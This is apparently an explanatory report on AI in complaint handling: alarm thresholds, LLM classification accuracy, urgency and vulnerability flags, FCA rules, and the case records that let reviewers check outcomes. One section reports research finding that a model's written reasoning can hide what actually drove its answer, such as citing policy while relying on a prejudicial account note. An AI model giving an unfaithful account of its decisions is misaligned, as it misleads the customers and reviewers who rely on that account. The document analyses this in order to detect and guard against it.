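A lower limit catches real faults sooner but produces far more false alarms. Suppose a fault adds 15 complaints a week to the category.

| The alarm sounds at | False alarms a year | Average wait to catch the fault |
|---|---|---|
| 53 or more (two deviations) | 219 | 1.6 weeks |
| 59 or more (three deviations) | 23 | 3.2 weeks |
| 53 or more, two weeks running | 6 | 4.2 weeks |

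If an analyst needs half a day to investigate each alarm, the two-deviation limit takes up about 110 working days a year, compared with 12 for the three-deviation limit, but the bank learns of the fault about a week and a half earlier. That could justify the extra work when a fault takes money from customers every day, but probably not when customers are complaining about the colour of the app.

These figures are optimistic because complaints don't arrive independently. One news story or claims company can bring in dozens at once. The average can also change. LBC reports that the extra complaints the Financial Ombudsman Service had not budgeted for this year come from many products and complaint types, not a single issue. If complaints in all the bank's categories rose by 15% and it kept its limits the same, it would get nearly 290 false alarms a year. Updating the averages would help, but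 a bank that updates them too quickly will start treating a slowly growing fault as normal.

This time the alarm is real. An analyst reads all 63 complaints, checks the accounts, and finds that a software change at the start of June delayed transfers that 24 of the customers had made in good time. The other 39 complaints are the usual mixture.

### How well language models sort complaints

All of this assumes that the software puts complaints in the right categories. Chai, Sun and Staddon (2026) tested this assumption in *Using Codebooks to Detect Cybercrime Topics in Text Narratives*, using complaints from the CFPB database. They labelled 1,357 complaints by hand as impostor scams or not, and 981 as identity theft or not. They then had five models from the GPT and Gemini families do the same, with and without a codebook, which gives the written definitions and examples that human coders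 work from.

They measured precision, the share of the complaints a model selected that belonged to the topic, and recall, the share of the topic's complaints that the model found. With the codebook, the models averaged 88% on both measures for impostor scams, and 83% precision and 94% recall for identity theft. Precision was about 20 percentage points lower for both topics without the codebook.

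Much of that gap comes from differing definitions. US consumer agencies describe identity theft broadly enough to include purchases on a stolen card, and models have presumably learned that usage, but the codebook excludes such purchases. A bank that asks a model to count "unfair fees" without defining the term would have the same problem.

The effect on a count can be large. Human labellers identified 187 impostor scams. Based on the published precision and recall, GPT 5.2 without a codebook would have counted about 350, and the newer GPT 5.5 about 205. A bank that upgraded from one to the other would see its count of scams fall by about 40% even if its complaints had not changed. With the codebook, both models would have counted between 165 and 181. A constant error has little effect on an alarm, because it affects the average and the new count alike, but a change of model can create a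 false trend or hide a real one.

The human labels were also imperfect. The three researchers tested their agreement on only ten complaints per topic before dividing up the rest, and later changed 38 of the scam labels. Under their codebook, labelers also accept a consumer's claim of identity theft unless the text contradicts it. This standard is reasonable for finding complaints worth studying, but much too generous for deciding a case.

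Chai and colleagues tested sorting into topics chosen in advance, which will not find a problem nobody has thought of. The evidence on grouping without preset topics comes from other kinds of text and is less encouraging. *LLM-as-a-qualitative-judge* (2025) compared several ways of grouping errors in machine-written text with a human annotator's groups. Classic clustering agreed with the human rather poorly. Asking a strong language model to form the groups worked well on small datasets, and building the groups up cumulatively was more robust, though the models still sometimes merged or split the human's groups. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?* (2026), a study of interviews with survivors of firearm violence, clustering reduced the machine's many labels to about the number the human coders had used, but left them less aligned with the human labels. In one case it matched the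 human label "Masculinity" with "Racial profiling and police bias". A group found by software therefore needs to be checked against the complaints themselves before it is treated as a finding.

### What the counts miss

AI-written complaints can share their wording without sharing a cause. National Law Review describes them as repetitive and unclear about the underlying facts, and the law firm CMS's *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints* warns that staff may struggle to work out what the complaint is. Software that compares whole texts may group such letters by style. The bank could have a model extract the product, date, event and loss from each letter and compare only those, but this might leave out the one detail that matters. Testing the group against evidence outside the text is safer. The bank can tell that the 24 customers share a cause because the transfer log shows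 the same fault on each of their accounts, however they or their chatbots described it. The same check protects against people who write to fit a known category, which Chai and colleagues raise as a risk of publishing codebooks.

Categories can also hide a new problem. In a category that normally gets 400 complaints a week, the three-deviation limit is 460, so 24 extra complaints would go unnoticed. They would also go unnoticed if the classifier spread them evenly over six categories, such as fees, transfers and credit records. Splitting large, vague categories into finer ones makes small increases easier to detect, but it also makes it more likely that complaints about one fault are scattered across several categories. Doubling the number of categories also roughly doubles the false alarms.

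Sometimes one complaint is enough to show that many customers are affected. If a customer points out that the bank's standard letter gives the wrong end date for a fixed interest rate, everyone who received that letter has the wrong date. The bank can't find such a fault by counting complaints, so it needs a simple way for handlers to report that a fault probably affects other people, and someone responsible for following up.

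The largest gap is the people who never complain. In the invented case, the fault delayed 1,000 transfers and led to 600 late fees, but only 24 of those 600 customers (4%) complained in the week of the alarm. Customers who don't complain may differ from those who do. If customers over 75 complain half as often as younger ones, a fault that affects only them must harm twice as many people to set off the same alarm. The CFPB database includes complainants' postcodes, and *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) used them to compare areas by education and by how urban they are. A bank could compare its complainants with its customers in the same way, using the far more detailed information it has about both.

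### The duty to find and correct recurring causes

The FCA requires UK financial firms to take reasonable steps to identify and remedy "any recurring or systemic problems". The rule's examples are analysing the causes of individual complaints, considering whether those causes affect other products or processes (including ones nobody has complained about), and correcting the causes where reasonable.

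The accompanying guidance says a firm should consider its position towards customers who may have lost out but have not complained. It should establish how widespread and serious the harm is, and whether it would be fair to contact them and offer redress. For the bank, that means 576 people who each paid a £25 fee because of its own fault, a total of £14,400. The guidance also suggests collecting the causes of complaints resolved within three business days, so Ms Hale's complaint should still be counted even if she gets a quick refund.

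Firms often analyse complaints without following through on what they find. The FCA's *Complaints and root cause analysis* (2024), a review of 40 firms, found that some seemed to treat the analysis itself as the goal. One firm's meeting minutes showed that staff had identified delays as a reason for complaints but done nothing about them. Another firm traced a rise in complaints to human error and supported its staff, but did not consider whether to improve its controls or compensate customers. Many of the firms that described changes they had made did not say whether they had checked that the changes worked.

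One of the better firms asked "why?" five times. In the FCA's example, this leads from a declined loan application to misleading marketing, and then to the lender having no process for testing what it sends to customers. For Ms Hale's fee, the same questions would lead from the late payment to the delayed transfer, then to the software change, and then perhaps to the bank's monitoring, which checked for failed transfers but not late ones. Refunding her deals with the late payment, but only fixing the last cause would stop it happening again.

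The FCA's policy statement *Improving the Complaints Reporting process* (PS25/19, 2025) replaces five complaints returns with one from 1 January 2027. Firms will report every six months, starting with January to June 2027, and each legal entity will report separately rather than combining figures across a group. New categories are meant to reduce the use of "Other". Firms must also report how many complaints come from customers they have identified as vulnerable, and how many arise from the firm's failure to respond to a vulnerability. The FCA will not publish those two figures, but it will publish firm-level data for firms with 500 or more complaints.

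Firms record each complaint in the return under its primary cause, which the FCA describes as the main driver or root cause. For Ms Hale that is the late transfer, not the fee, but the bank can only know this after investigating. If it keeps the category its classifier assigned when her email arrived, the return will show a complaint about fees. The handler who closes the case should therefore confirm or correct the category. Even if every category is correct, a six-monthly return is too slow to catch a fault like this one, so firms will still need their own weekly counts.

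### Checking a pattern and acting on it

A pattern is checkable if someone who was not involved can reconstruct the group and disagree with the conclusion. This requires three things.

The record of a pattern has to list the complaints it covers, because a reviewer can't check a claim like "38% of late-fee complaints involved delayed transfers" without the 63 case numbers, a note of which 24 fit, and the log entry for each. It also has to include the grouping rule, with the model version, the similarity threshold, the category definition, the dates and the average used to set the alarm limit. The analyst should write down why she thinks the software change caused the delays and which other explanations she ruled out. The FCA's guidance suggests keeping records of the analysis and of what senior staff decided in response.

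She should keep the same record for alarms she dismisses. With about 23 false alarms a year, she will get used to dismissing them, and a colleague can find one she dismissed wrongly only if she recorded it.

Suppose the bank confirms the pattern on Wednesday 17 June. Ten of the 24 complaints are still open, and the other 14 customers have already received an automated reply explaining the late-fee policy. The bank should attach the finding to the ten open cases and stop sending that reply until the system also checks the transfer log. A handler still has to confirm the delay on each account and look for further harm, such as a late-payment mark on a credit record. None of this extends the deadlines, and the deadline for the complaint about Ms Hale's transfer is still 29 June.

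The bank should also contact the 14 customers it has already answered, without waiting for them to write again. Whether the automated reply was an error, and who is accountable for it, are separate questions. The 39 other complaints in the group need individual decisions. The bank should not refund them all just because they arrived in the same week. Nor should a handler assume that a customer forgot to pay because the analyst left the complaint out of the 24, since she may have missed one.

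After the repair, the bank should look at the transfer log as well as the weekly count. Complaints might fall back to 40 because transfers now arrive on time, or because customers have given up complaining.

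## Risk flags: marking the cases that cannot wait

A risk flag marks a single case where the person or the matter may need urgent or special treatment. The weekly count of late-fee complaints helped the invented bank find the fault behind Ms Hale's fee, but it could not show which of the 63 customers had no money left for food. A flag is meant to identify such customers and give someone a reason to look at their cases soon, though it can be wrong.

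| Subject | What a complaint might include | What a delay could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Danger to the person | "I can't see a way out of this any more" | A life |
| Vulnerability | "My husband dealt with all this until he died in May" | She agrees to something she has not understood |
| Product safety | "The charger melted a hole in the carpet" | The next one starts a fire |
| Fraud | "Your security team says I must move my savings today" | Money that nobody can recover |
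| Legal deadline | "The court hearing is on 22 June" | The chance to defend the case |

Vulnerability is the hardest of these to define. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most state benefits in Great Britain, told a parliamentary committee that it broadly counts people as vulnerable if they have complex needs and require extra support to access its benefits. By that definition, whether someone is vulnerable depends partly on the service they are using. A recently bereaved customer might accept a £25 refund without help but need a lot of help to deal with her late husband's loan.

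A fraud flag can mean that the customer is a victim or that the bank suspects her of lying, and the two call for opposite treatment. Each flag should therefore show its subject and the words that triggered it. Flagging deadlines requires the least AI, because the bank can calculate its own deadlines and needs software only to find dates it does not already hold, such as the date of a court hearing.

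### Urgency and anger

Software that ranks complaints by sentiment tends to put the angriest first. One customer writes in capitals that the app's new colour is a disgrace. Another writes, "Sorry to trouble you, but my card has stopped working and I need to pay for a taxi to dialysis." The first complaint may well score higher, but only the second is urgent. If Ms Hale had mentioned in passing that the £25 was her food money for the week, her score would hardly have changed.

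A system that reads for meaning can make the same mistake. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TickIt*, describe a tool that ByteDance's cloud business uses to pass urgent support requests to specialists. When they examined its errors, they noticed that customers who exaggerated could trigger needless escalations, and that the tool could overlook a serious problem if the customer described it blandly. They do not count how often each happened.

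They also found that the same words can describe very different problems. "Multiple instances have encountered errors" may be critical if it concerns basic infrastructure but routine if it concerns a batch job that will run again. At a bank, "my card was declined" matters much more when the customer has no other way to pay.

An organisation may still want to identify angry customers, perhaps because they are about to leave. ByteDance's tool escalates intense complaints to customer managers partly for that reason. But this is a commercial priority, and these complaints should go in a separate queue from those involving danger to life.

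### How many flags are right

Suppose 200 of the bank's 20,000 monthly complainants are at serious risk. Nobody at the bank knows this number, because finding it would mean investigating every case properly.

Suppose 200 of 20,000 people are at risk. Sensitivity is the share of people at risk whom the software flags. At 90% sensitivity, it flags 180 of the 200 and misses 20. Specificity is the share of people not at risk whom the software leaves unflagged. At 95% specificity, it leaves 18,810 of the other 19,800 unflagged and wrongly flags 990.

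| | At serious risk | Not at serious risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 180 | 990 | 1,170 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 18,810 | 18,830 |
| Total | 200 | 19,800 | 20,000 |

The share of flags that are correct, called precision, is 180 ÷ 1,170, or about 15%. (Sensitivity is another name for recall.) The other 85% are wrong, even though both of the software's percentages sound high. People who are not at risk outnumber those who are by 99 to 1, so the 5% of them flagged by mistake far outnumber the 180 people flagged correctly.

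The share of correct flags therefore depends on how rare the risk is, so a supplier can easily mislead a buyer by testing on a sample where the risk is common. If a supplier tested the same software on 100 complaints from people at risk and 100 from people who were not, the software would raise 95 flags, 90 of them correct. The supplier could truthfully advertise that 95% of its flags were correct.

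A 15% share of correct flags is not in itself a reason to reject the software, because checking all 1,170 flags at five minutes each takes about 98 hours a month, less than one full-time handler works, and finds 180 people. The 20 people the software misses are a bigger concern than the false flags.

### Moving the threshold

The software scores each complaint and flags those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold flags more of the people at risk, but also more people who are not. The table below assumes that the scores in the two groups follow bell curves of equal width.

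| Specificity | Sensitivity | Flags a month | Share correct | People missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 73% | 343 | 42% | 55 |
| 95% | 90% | 1,170 | 15% | 20 |
| 90% | 95% | 2,170 | 9% | 10 |
| 80% | 98% | 4,156 | 5% | 4 |

Moving from the second row to the third, the bank finds ten more people but has 1,000 more flags to check, which takes about eight hours per person found. The next step finds six more people, at about 28 hours each. That may be worth the time if the risk is suicide, but not if the customer would merely prefer large print. The bank can set a different threshold for each subject.

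Reducing both errors at once requires better information, such as the account history behind the complaint. Using it would intrude on people's privacy, since the software would search everyone's finances for signs of trouble.

Any threshold short of flagging everyone will miss some people at serious risk, so unflagged cases still need a route to a person. At the original threshold, about one in 940 unflagged complaints comes from someone at serious risk. Even if the bank sends its 12,000 automated replies only to unflagged cases, about 13 of the 20 missed people will get one, assuming they are spread evenly across unflagged complaints.

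Every automated reply should therefore offer an easy way to reach a handler, and the software should reread the case whenever the customer writes again. Neither step helps someone who gives up after the first reply, so staff also need to sample unflagged cases. (What should happen once a case has a flag is a question of handover.)

### TickIt: flags that change as the conversation goes on

ByteDance's cloud business, Volcano Engine, put TickIt into service in August 2024. Each time a customer's conversation with a support analyst progresses, a large language model reads the latest messages and assigns the ticket to a category such as system failure, customer complaint or asset loss, or to "Others" if it needs no escalation. The model must set out its reasoning before it chooses a category.

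If the ticket needs escalating, the system looks for duplicates. The model summarises the problem and names the product. The system then turns this summary into a vector and compares it with the vectors of open tickets it has already escalated. If the closest match is similar enough, the system links the new ticket to the old one and rewrites the shared description to fit both. Liu and colleagues got the best results with a similarity threshold of 0.88, which gave this step a precision of about 93% and a recall of about 85%.

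Otherwise the responsible team gets an alert with the summary and buttons to vote it up or down. The developers use the votes to train the model further.

Merging duplicate complaints works for a server fault because one repair helps everyone, but it would be dangerous for people at risk. If two customers write that they want to die, they have described the same problem, and each still needs a phone call. The bank could merge the 24 late-transfer complaints for its engineers, but it should keep each customer's risk flags separate.

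By the end of December 2024, TickIt had processed 20,066 tickets and escalated 2,012 of them. Staff voted on 472 of the escalations, and about 81% of the votes were favourable. Liu and colleagues trained the model on 312 of these tickets and tested it on the latest 160. With instructions alone, the model had reached 81.7% precision and 82.1% recall. Training raised recall to 91.2% and left precision almost unchanged at 81.8%.

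The recall figure is weaker evidence about missed cases than it seems, because TickIt had already escalated all 160 test tickets. The test therefore leaves out every serious ticket that TickIt never escalated. If the 81% approval rate also held for the test tickets, a program that flagged all of them would have scored 81% precision and 100% recall.

With the same kind of instructions, the small model Qwen2.5-7B had 92% precision but only 35% recall, possibly because nobody had tuned the instructions for it. A team that checked only whether the flags were right would have chosen that model and missed about two-thirds of the tickets that needed flagging.

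Liu and colleagues also report that problems took 39% less time to fix when TickIt escalated them than when staff did. Some of that difference may reflect the kinds of problem each tended to escalate.

### Benefit claimants' messages and letters

DWP has two live systems that do much the same job as the bank's. The first reads about 2 million messages a month from people who claim Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, an official record from October 2025, the software searches each message for particular words and phrases, weights them and estimates the probability that the message is urgent. DWP considered large language models but does not currently use them for this.

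In 2024, 15.3% of the tool's flags were correct (its precision), about the same share as at the invented bank. It caught 79.7% of urgent messages (its recall) and missed about one in five. A miss does less harm here than at the bank, because case managers still read every message and can add or remove flags themselves, whereas nobody at the bank reads the complaints that get automated replies.

The true recall may be lower. The developers took their urgency labels from flags that specialist staff had added by hand, and only to messages containing certain keywords. An urgent message without a keyword could therefore be labelled non-urgent. If DWP measured performance against the same kind of labels, failing to flag such a message would not count as a miss, and correctly flagging it would count as an error.

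DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* describes the second system, which processes letters. It handles about 25,000 scanned documents a day, including handwritten ones. The system converts each document to text, removes personal details and checks it for eight kinds of vulnerability, such as domestic abuse or financial hardship. For each kind, BART, a language model from Facebook, estimates whether a statement like "this letter is about suicide" follows from the text.

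This method identifies the subject of a letter, which does not always indicate danger. A widow who writes to stop the pension of a husband who took his own life may match the suicide theme without being at risk herself, though a sensible reader would still want to see her letter early.

Every day the system produces a list of document numbers and themes. Staff look up the letters on the list and decide whether to act. The older casework processes continue alongside the system.

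There is much less evidence on how well this system works. Before launch, the developers tested it on at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, some public examples and two real letters with the personal details removed. It passed, but this shows little about how it performs on 25,000 real documents a day. Staff then checked its daily output in live use, but that can only reveal wrong flags, because missed letters never appear in the output. The official record includes no figures for precision or recall.

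In *DWP AI*, Dent asked whether the department was confident that the scanner picked up every vulnerable person. The published material does not answer her question. When an MP asked about the system's effectiveness in February 2025, the minister replied that DWP had widely adopted it because of its "positive impact on customer experience", according to Parallel Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2025). DWP's *Advanced Customer Support* (2025) reports that staff escalated 126 cases through the system between 6 December 2023 and the end of March 2024, but does not give the number of letters the system had read or flagged.

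The scanner outlasted two other DWP prototypes. The Independent reported in January 2025 that the scanner remained in use and that claimants were not told about it. DWP's record of 27 November 2025 lists it as in production and still being improved. DWP's *Personal information charter* tells claimants about AI and profiling in general terms but does not name the scanner.

### People the software may not recognise

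The Financial Ombudsman Service's warning that automated sorting could filter out unusual vulnerabilities applies to both rigid and opaque systems. A rigid system flags only what its makers listed, and an exhausted carer who has started missing her own medical appointments might fit none of the eight themes. If the system is opaque, nobody can see why her letter was not flagged and so correct the rule.

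The service has asked the FCA for guidance asking firms to show that their automated sorting actively identifies and supports vulnerable customers. It also wants the guidance to reinforce that consumers can ask for human review and a plain-English explanation where AI influenced an outcome. These requests do not bind firms. If the FCA agreed, though, a firm could no longer defend its software by citing the people it had helped. The firm would need evidence of the software's sensitivity, meaning the share of vulnerable customers it identifies, and getting that evidence would require looking for those it had missed.

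The service receives very few complaints about firms' use of AI. This is weak reassurance, because a customer whose complaint should have been flagged will rarely know that it was not.

Plainly worded messages are the most common hard case. "I can't pay and I'm not bothered what happens now" could express defiance or despair, and it contains no obvious keyword. DWP acknowledges that unusual spelling can cause errors in its message tool. The tool's developers also removed emojis and punctuation from the training data, although a row of crying faces may be the clearest sign of distress in a short message.

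Complaints in a foreign language may never reach the model in a form it can use. As of April 2025, DWP's letter scanner worked only on letters in English, so even a letter in Welsh had to wait for the ordinary process. Machine translation would help, but it can turn an idiom for despair into a remark about tiredness. The safest rule is probably to send a complaint to a person whenever the software has not been tested in its language, and to treat the absence of a flag as no evidence either way about risk.

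AI-polished writing could cause the software to miss urgent cases or flag ones that are not urgent. A chatbot may turn "we haven't eaten since Tuesday" into "I have experienced considerable financial hardship", which loses the urgency. It may also add "severe emotional distress" to a complaint about a parking charge. PublicTechnology's *DWP targets use of digital in identifying and supporting customer needs* (2025) reports that, according to the department's top official, AI can spot a need for support partly from how people write. Polishing removes much of that evidence. The ombudsman prefers to hear a consumer's experience in their "authentic voice", but also notes that vulnerable people may find AI particularly helpful. Some of the people the software most needs to recognise may therefore send polished letters.

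A firm can test for all this before launch. It could take 200 past complaints from people it knows were at risk, have them translated and polished, and count how many are still flagged.

### Manual queues miss people too

Supporters of these systems can fairly reply that people also miss things. Before DWP introduced its message tool, flagging by hand took more than 24 hours, and letters could wait longer because there were so many. One member of staff called the scanner "a safety net in place for those who otherwise would have been missed".

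Big Issue reported that Mel Stride, then the minister in charge of DWP, claimed the technology "massively outperforms human beings". He was surely right about speed, but it would take a direct comparison to show whether the technology also finds more of the people at risk.

To measure how well the software flags people at risk, an organisation would take a random sample of new cases before anyone had sorted them. Experienced staff who could not see the flags would establish who was at risk, phoning people when the written complaint left doubt. The organisation could then count how many of the people at risk the software had flagged, how many staff had found through the ordinary queue, and how long each method took. If one complainant in 100 is at risk, a sample of 3,500 would contain about 35 of them, enough to estimate sensitivity (the share of people at risk whom the software flags) to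 within roughly ten percentage points.

The comparison should also include staff working with the software, since that is what most organisations would use. Flags bring some cases forward, which pushes the rest back. If staff read the unflagged cases later or less carefully, the 180 people the software finds may get help sooner, while the 20 it misses may wait longer than before.

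## Reviewability: the record that lets someone else check a response

A response is reviewable if the organisation has recorded enough for someone who was not involved to check how it reached the outcome and whether the outcome was right. The reviewer could be a manager, an ombudsman's investigator or a judge. They may start months later, after the handler has left and the supplier has replaced the model, so they depend on what the organisation stored at the time.

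*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) develops the idea from English administrative law, which courts use to check decisions by public bodies. A judge usually asks whether the right official made the decision, considered everything relevant and nothing irrelevant, and had the facts right, rather than whether she would have decided the same way. She can do this without knowing what the official was thinking. A reviewer can similarly check what went into a model, what came out and what people did with it. Reviewing complaints must go further, because an ombudsman also decides whether the outcome was right.

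### Records from purchase to investigation

Cobbe and colleagues divide an automated decision process into four stages and look for useful records at each. Commissioning covers why the organisation wanted the system, what risks it foresaw and what it bought. Model building covers how developers collected and prepared the data, then trained and tested the model. Decision-making covers how the organisation set the system up, what happened in each case and what followed from the decision. Investigation covers audits and disclosures, including what the organisation handed over, to whom and why.

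The outcome of a single complaint can depend on any of these. Suppose the bank left the transfer log out of the drafting system's data sources because connecting it would have cost too much. A reviewer would need the minutes of that decision, as well as Ms Hale's file, to learn why the system overlooks late transfers in every case.

Suppliers usually hold the records of how a model was built, so the bank needs a contract that gives it access to them. In an Australian case that Cobbe and colleagues cite, an applicant could not find out how software had calculated rental subsidies because the system was a third party's protected intellectual property.

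For individual cases, they insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to drift from written procedure. The bank's manual may require handlers to open the transfer log before they refuse to refund a late fee, but the requirement is not evidence that a particular handler did so.

### Transparency, explanation and auditability

Transparency here means publishing that an organisation uses AI and what for. For example, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* from EWOSA, South Australia's energy and water ombudsman, lists seven current uses, rules out final decisions by AI, and mentions an internal register of each tool's purpose, owner, safeguards and approval status. A complainant can learn from it that AI may have helped to draft her letter, but not whether it did or what staff changed. Publishing such a statement and keeping good case records are separate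 practices, and an organisation can do either without the other.

An explanation gives reasons for an outcome. "Your payment arrived after the due date" is a true explanation of Ms Hale's fee, but a reviewer needs other evidence to discover that the bank caused the delay.

Auditability means that someone can check many cases together, for example to estimate how many of a month's 8,000 AI drafts left out part of the complaint. It depends on the bank recording every case in the same form. If handlers kept careful notes, each in their own style, every case might be reviewable but an audit would be painfully slow. If the bank kept only a spreadsheet of outcomes, an auditor could follow the refusal rate from month to month but could not tell whether any particular refusal was right. (Drawing samples from the records is a matter for auditing.)

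### The case record

The case record is the stored evidence of what the system and the staff saw, produced, changed and decided in one case. In the invented example, the system drafted a refusal of Ms Hale's complaint on Tuesday 16 June. The bank confirmed the late-transfer pattern the next day, when hers was one of the ten complaints still open, and a handler approved the refusal on Thursday 18 June.

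| Field | What to store | Ms Hale's case |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint as received | Original words, attachments, time and channel | Email of 8 June about a late transfer and a £25 fee |
| Data and policy retrieved | The values and passages themselves, with dates, and any failed search | Loan account: payment due 3 June, received 5 June; late-fee policy; no search of the transfer log |
| Versions | Model, settings and full instructions | The model's exact version; drafting instructions, version 14 |
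| Output | Every label, summary and draft, before anyone edits it | Summary: "Customer disputes late fee"; draft refusal of 16 June |
| Checks run | Each check and its result | Draft agrees with policy: pass |
| Human edits | The text before and after | "Dear Customer" became "Dear Ms Hale" |
| Approver | Who, with what authority, and what the screen showed | A handler, who saw the summary and the draft |
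| Reasons | The facts and rule relied on, and who wrote them | "Payment late, fee correct", by the handler |
| Time spent | When the approver opened the case and approved it | 40 seconds on 18 June |
| Message sent | Exact text, address and time | Refusal, emailed on 18 June |
| Later challenge | What the complainant disputed and what came of it | Complaint to the ombudsman in November |

EWOSA's online form uses AI to ask complainants follow-up questions and suggest clearer wording. This probably helps people, but an organisation with such a form should store what the complainant typed before the suggestions, or a reviewer may mistake AI-suggested wording for the complainant's own.

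The bank should store the policy passage itself, not just a link, because the linked page may change. It should also record failed searches, so that a reviewer can tell them apart from searches the system never made. If the system searched the transfer log and got no answer, the bank has a technical fault to repair, whereas if it never searched, somebody has to change how the system works.

An automated reply has no approver, edits or time spent. The record should state this, since an empty field could also mean the bank lost the information. It should also name the manager who authorised the system to send that kind of reply.

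The time spent is weak evidence on its own. Forty seconds is too short to investigate a late transfer, but ten minutes may include a break. Whether the approver checked the response is a question about human oversight. The system should record all these fields as events happen, because a handler who fills them in after a challenge will rely on memory and know what is at stake.

### One refusal, reviewed twice

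The bank tells Ms Hale by letter that it charges a late fee when a payment arrives after its due date, that hers was due on 3 June and arrived on 5 June, and that it will not refund the £25. The letter includes the required information about the ombudsman. In November she complains to the ombudsman, and an investigator asks the bank for its file.

With the full record, the investigator starts with the email and sees that Ms Hale complained about a late transfer, which the summary left out. The system then retrieved only the loan account and the late-fee policy, so its draft was consistent with all the material it had. The dates show a further mistake. The draft was written on 16 June, and nobody withdrew it when the bank attached its finding about late transfers to her case on 17 June. The handler approved the draft on 18 June without seeing the finding.

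The investigator opens the log entry stored with that finding and confirms that Ms Hale gave her instruction on 1 June, in good time, so the refusal was wrong. The bank can now search for other drafts that its system wrote before 17 June and its handlers approved afterwards.

With only the letter and Ms Hale's copy of her email, the investigator can see that the bank failed to address the transfer. She can ask for the transfer log and, if it still exists, establish that the fee was unfair. The bank can then correct the outcome without a case record, but only by repeating the investigation. The investigator still cannot tell whether the system overlooked the transfer or a handler deleted a paragraph about it, or whether the bank already knew of the fault. If the bank deletes transfer logs after 90 days and this one is gone, even the outcome depends on how far she believes Ms Hale.

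The bank could also have sent this letter, word for word, to a customer whose claim it was right to refuse, such as one who forgot to pay on 3 June and paid two days later. A full record of his case would include a search of the transfer log that found no earlier instruction, and the bank could use it to defend its refusal in minutes.

### Why the model's own account is weak evidence

A model's explanation of why it refused is useful to a reviewer only if it is faithful, meaning that it describes the process that actually produced the answer. This applies both to an explanation the reviewer requests, which might save time, and to a chain of thought, the reasoning that many current models write out before they answer, which a bank could store as the reason for the refusal.

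Researchers often test this by asking a model the same question with and without a hint that points to a particular answer. If the hint makes the model switch to that answer, it should appear in the model's written reasoning if that reasoning is faithful. In tests of reasoning models by Chen and colleagues in 2025, it appeared less than 20% of the time, according to the summary in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure, in which a misleading hint changes the answer but the written reasoning stays almost the same and never includes the hint. In such cases, the prompt has influenced the answer without acting through the reasoning.

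In a complaints system, a model might refuse a refund because of an old account note such as "complains a lot" but cite only the late-fee policy.

Similar failures occur without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) describes work by Arcuschin and colleagues, who looked for contradictions in models' answers. A model may answer yes to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?", which suggests that something other than the stated reasoning determined its answers. The paper's counterfactual experiments, which change part of the input to see whether the answer changes, found many more cases, including some where the reasoning omitted important parts of the decision. The paper presents these cases as examples, so they do not show how common the problem is.

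*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews research which found that models can appear faithful while leaving out key factors, and that the problem varies sharply between model families. A bank therefore cannot assume that a reassuring test result for one supplier's model applies to another's.

*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when a model needed it to perform the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* tested the effect of inserting errors into models' reasoning and found that the role of the reasoning depends on how hard the task is. A complicated pension claim might therefore produce more faithful reasoning than a complaint about a £25 fee, which a current model can probably answer without working anything out. The percentages from tests on planted hints don't transfer directly to either kind of complaint.

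*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) argues that the practical danger is misplaced trust, because a model's reasoning can be persuasive without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. A bank can still store this reasoning, but should file it as model output. The reasons field should contain a justification that someone can check against evidence, such as "the transfer log contains no instruction before 3 June". A reviewer can verify that statement without knowing how the model works.

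A sound justification does not rule out a hidden influence. If the model refuses borderline refunds more often to people with foreign names, each refusal may still be justifiable under the policy. To detect the bias, someone has to compare many cases, or change the name in one case and see whether the answer changes.

### Why running the case again may give a different reply

Language models usually choose each piece of text at random, with more likely pieces chosen more often. *Position* (2026) describes this process as two random draws. The model first draws its reasoning based on the prompt, then draws its answer based on both the prompt and the reasoning. A drafting system often adds more draws by having a model summarise the complaint before a separate model call writes the reply.

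Suppose the summary of Ms Hale's email mentions the late transfer in 40% of runs. The draft offers a refund in 75% of those runs and always refuses one when the summary omits the transfer. The system therefore offers a refund in 0.4 × 0.75 = 30% of all runs and refuses in 70%. If the investigator reruns the case once and gets a refund offer, she might suspect the bank of altering its records, even though 30% of runs would produce an offer with unaltered records. If she gets a refusal, it may be based on a different summary from the one in June.

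The bank can set its software to choose the most likely piece of text every time. That removes most of the randomness, but small differences in how computers calculate can still change the choice when two pieces are almost equally likely.

By November the supplier may have updated or withdrawn the model. A new version can behave quite differently, as Chai and colleagues found when two versions of GPT sorted the same complaints. The bank may also have rewritten its instructions or its fee policy. A reviewer can see what has changed from the recorded version numbers, but cannot rerun a withdrawn model. The stored output is therefore the only reliable evidence of what the system wrote.

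Reruns are better suited to testing for hidden influences. If the bank still has the original inputs and model, it can run the case 100 times with the note "complains a lot" and 100 times without it. Refusal rates of 70% with the note and 40% without it would be strong evidence that the note affects decisions, but would not prove that it caused the refusal in June. The bank should run this test soon after a challenge, while the model is still available.

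### What UK rules and ombudsmen require

The FCA requires firms to keep a record of each complaint and "the measures taken for its resolution". They must keep it for three years from the date they received the complaint, or five for complaints about the management of certain investment funds. The bank must therefore keep Ms Hale's record until June 2029. At 20,000 complaints a month, it will hold about 720,000 records at any time. A long dispute could outlast the retention period, so the bank should not delete anything about an open case.

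The rule does not mention AI. Read broadly, it could count the draft, the data behind it and the handler's approval as measures taken to resolve the complaint. But a narrow reading would require only a note that the bank refused the claim and wrote to the customer on 18 June, which would leave the investigator with little more than the letter.

In its February 2026 evidence to the Mills review, the Financial Ombudsman Service asked for clear expectations on record-keeping. It also wants the FCA to expect firms to give both the ombudsman and the consumer a clear rationale of how AI contributed to an outcome. A firm could have a model write a plausible rationale after the event, but it would be harder to satisfy a request for the case record that way.

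The service singles out disputes in which no human took part, such as when a consumer's AI agent dealt directly with a firm's chatbot. If the consumer and the firm later disagree about what the chatbot offered, no person witnessed the exchange. Each side may hold its own transcript, and the firm would need to show that nobody had altered its copy.

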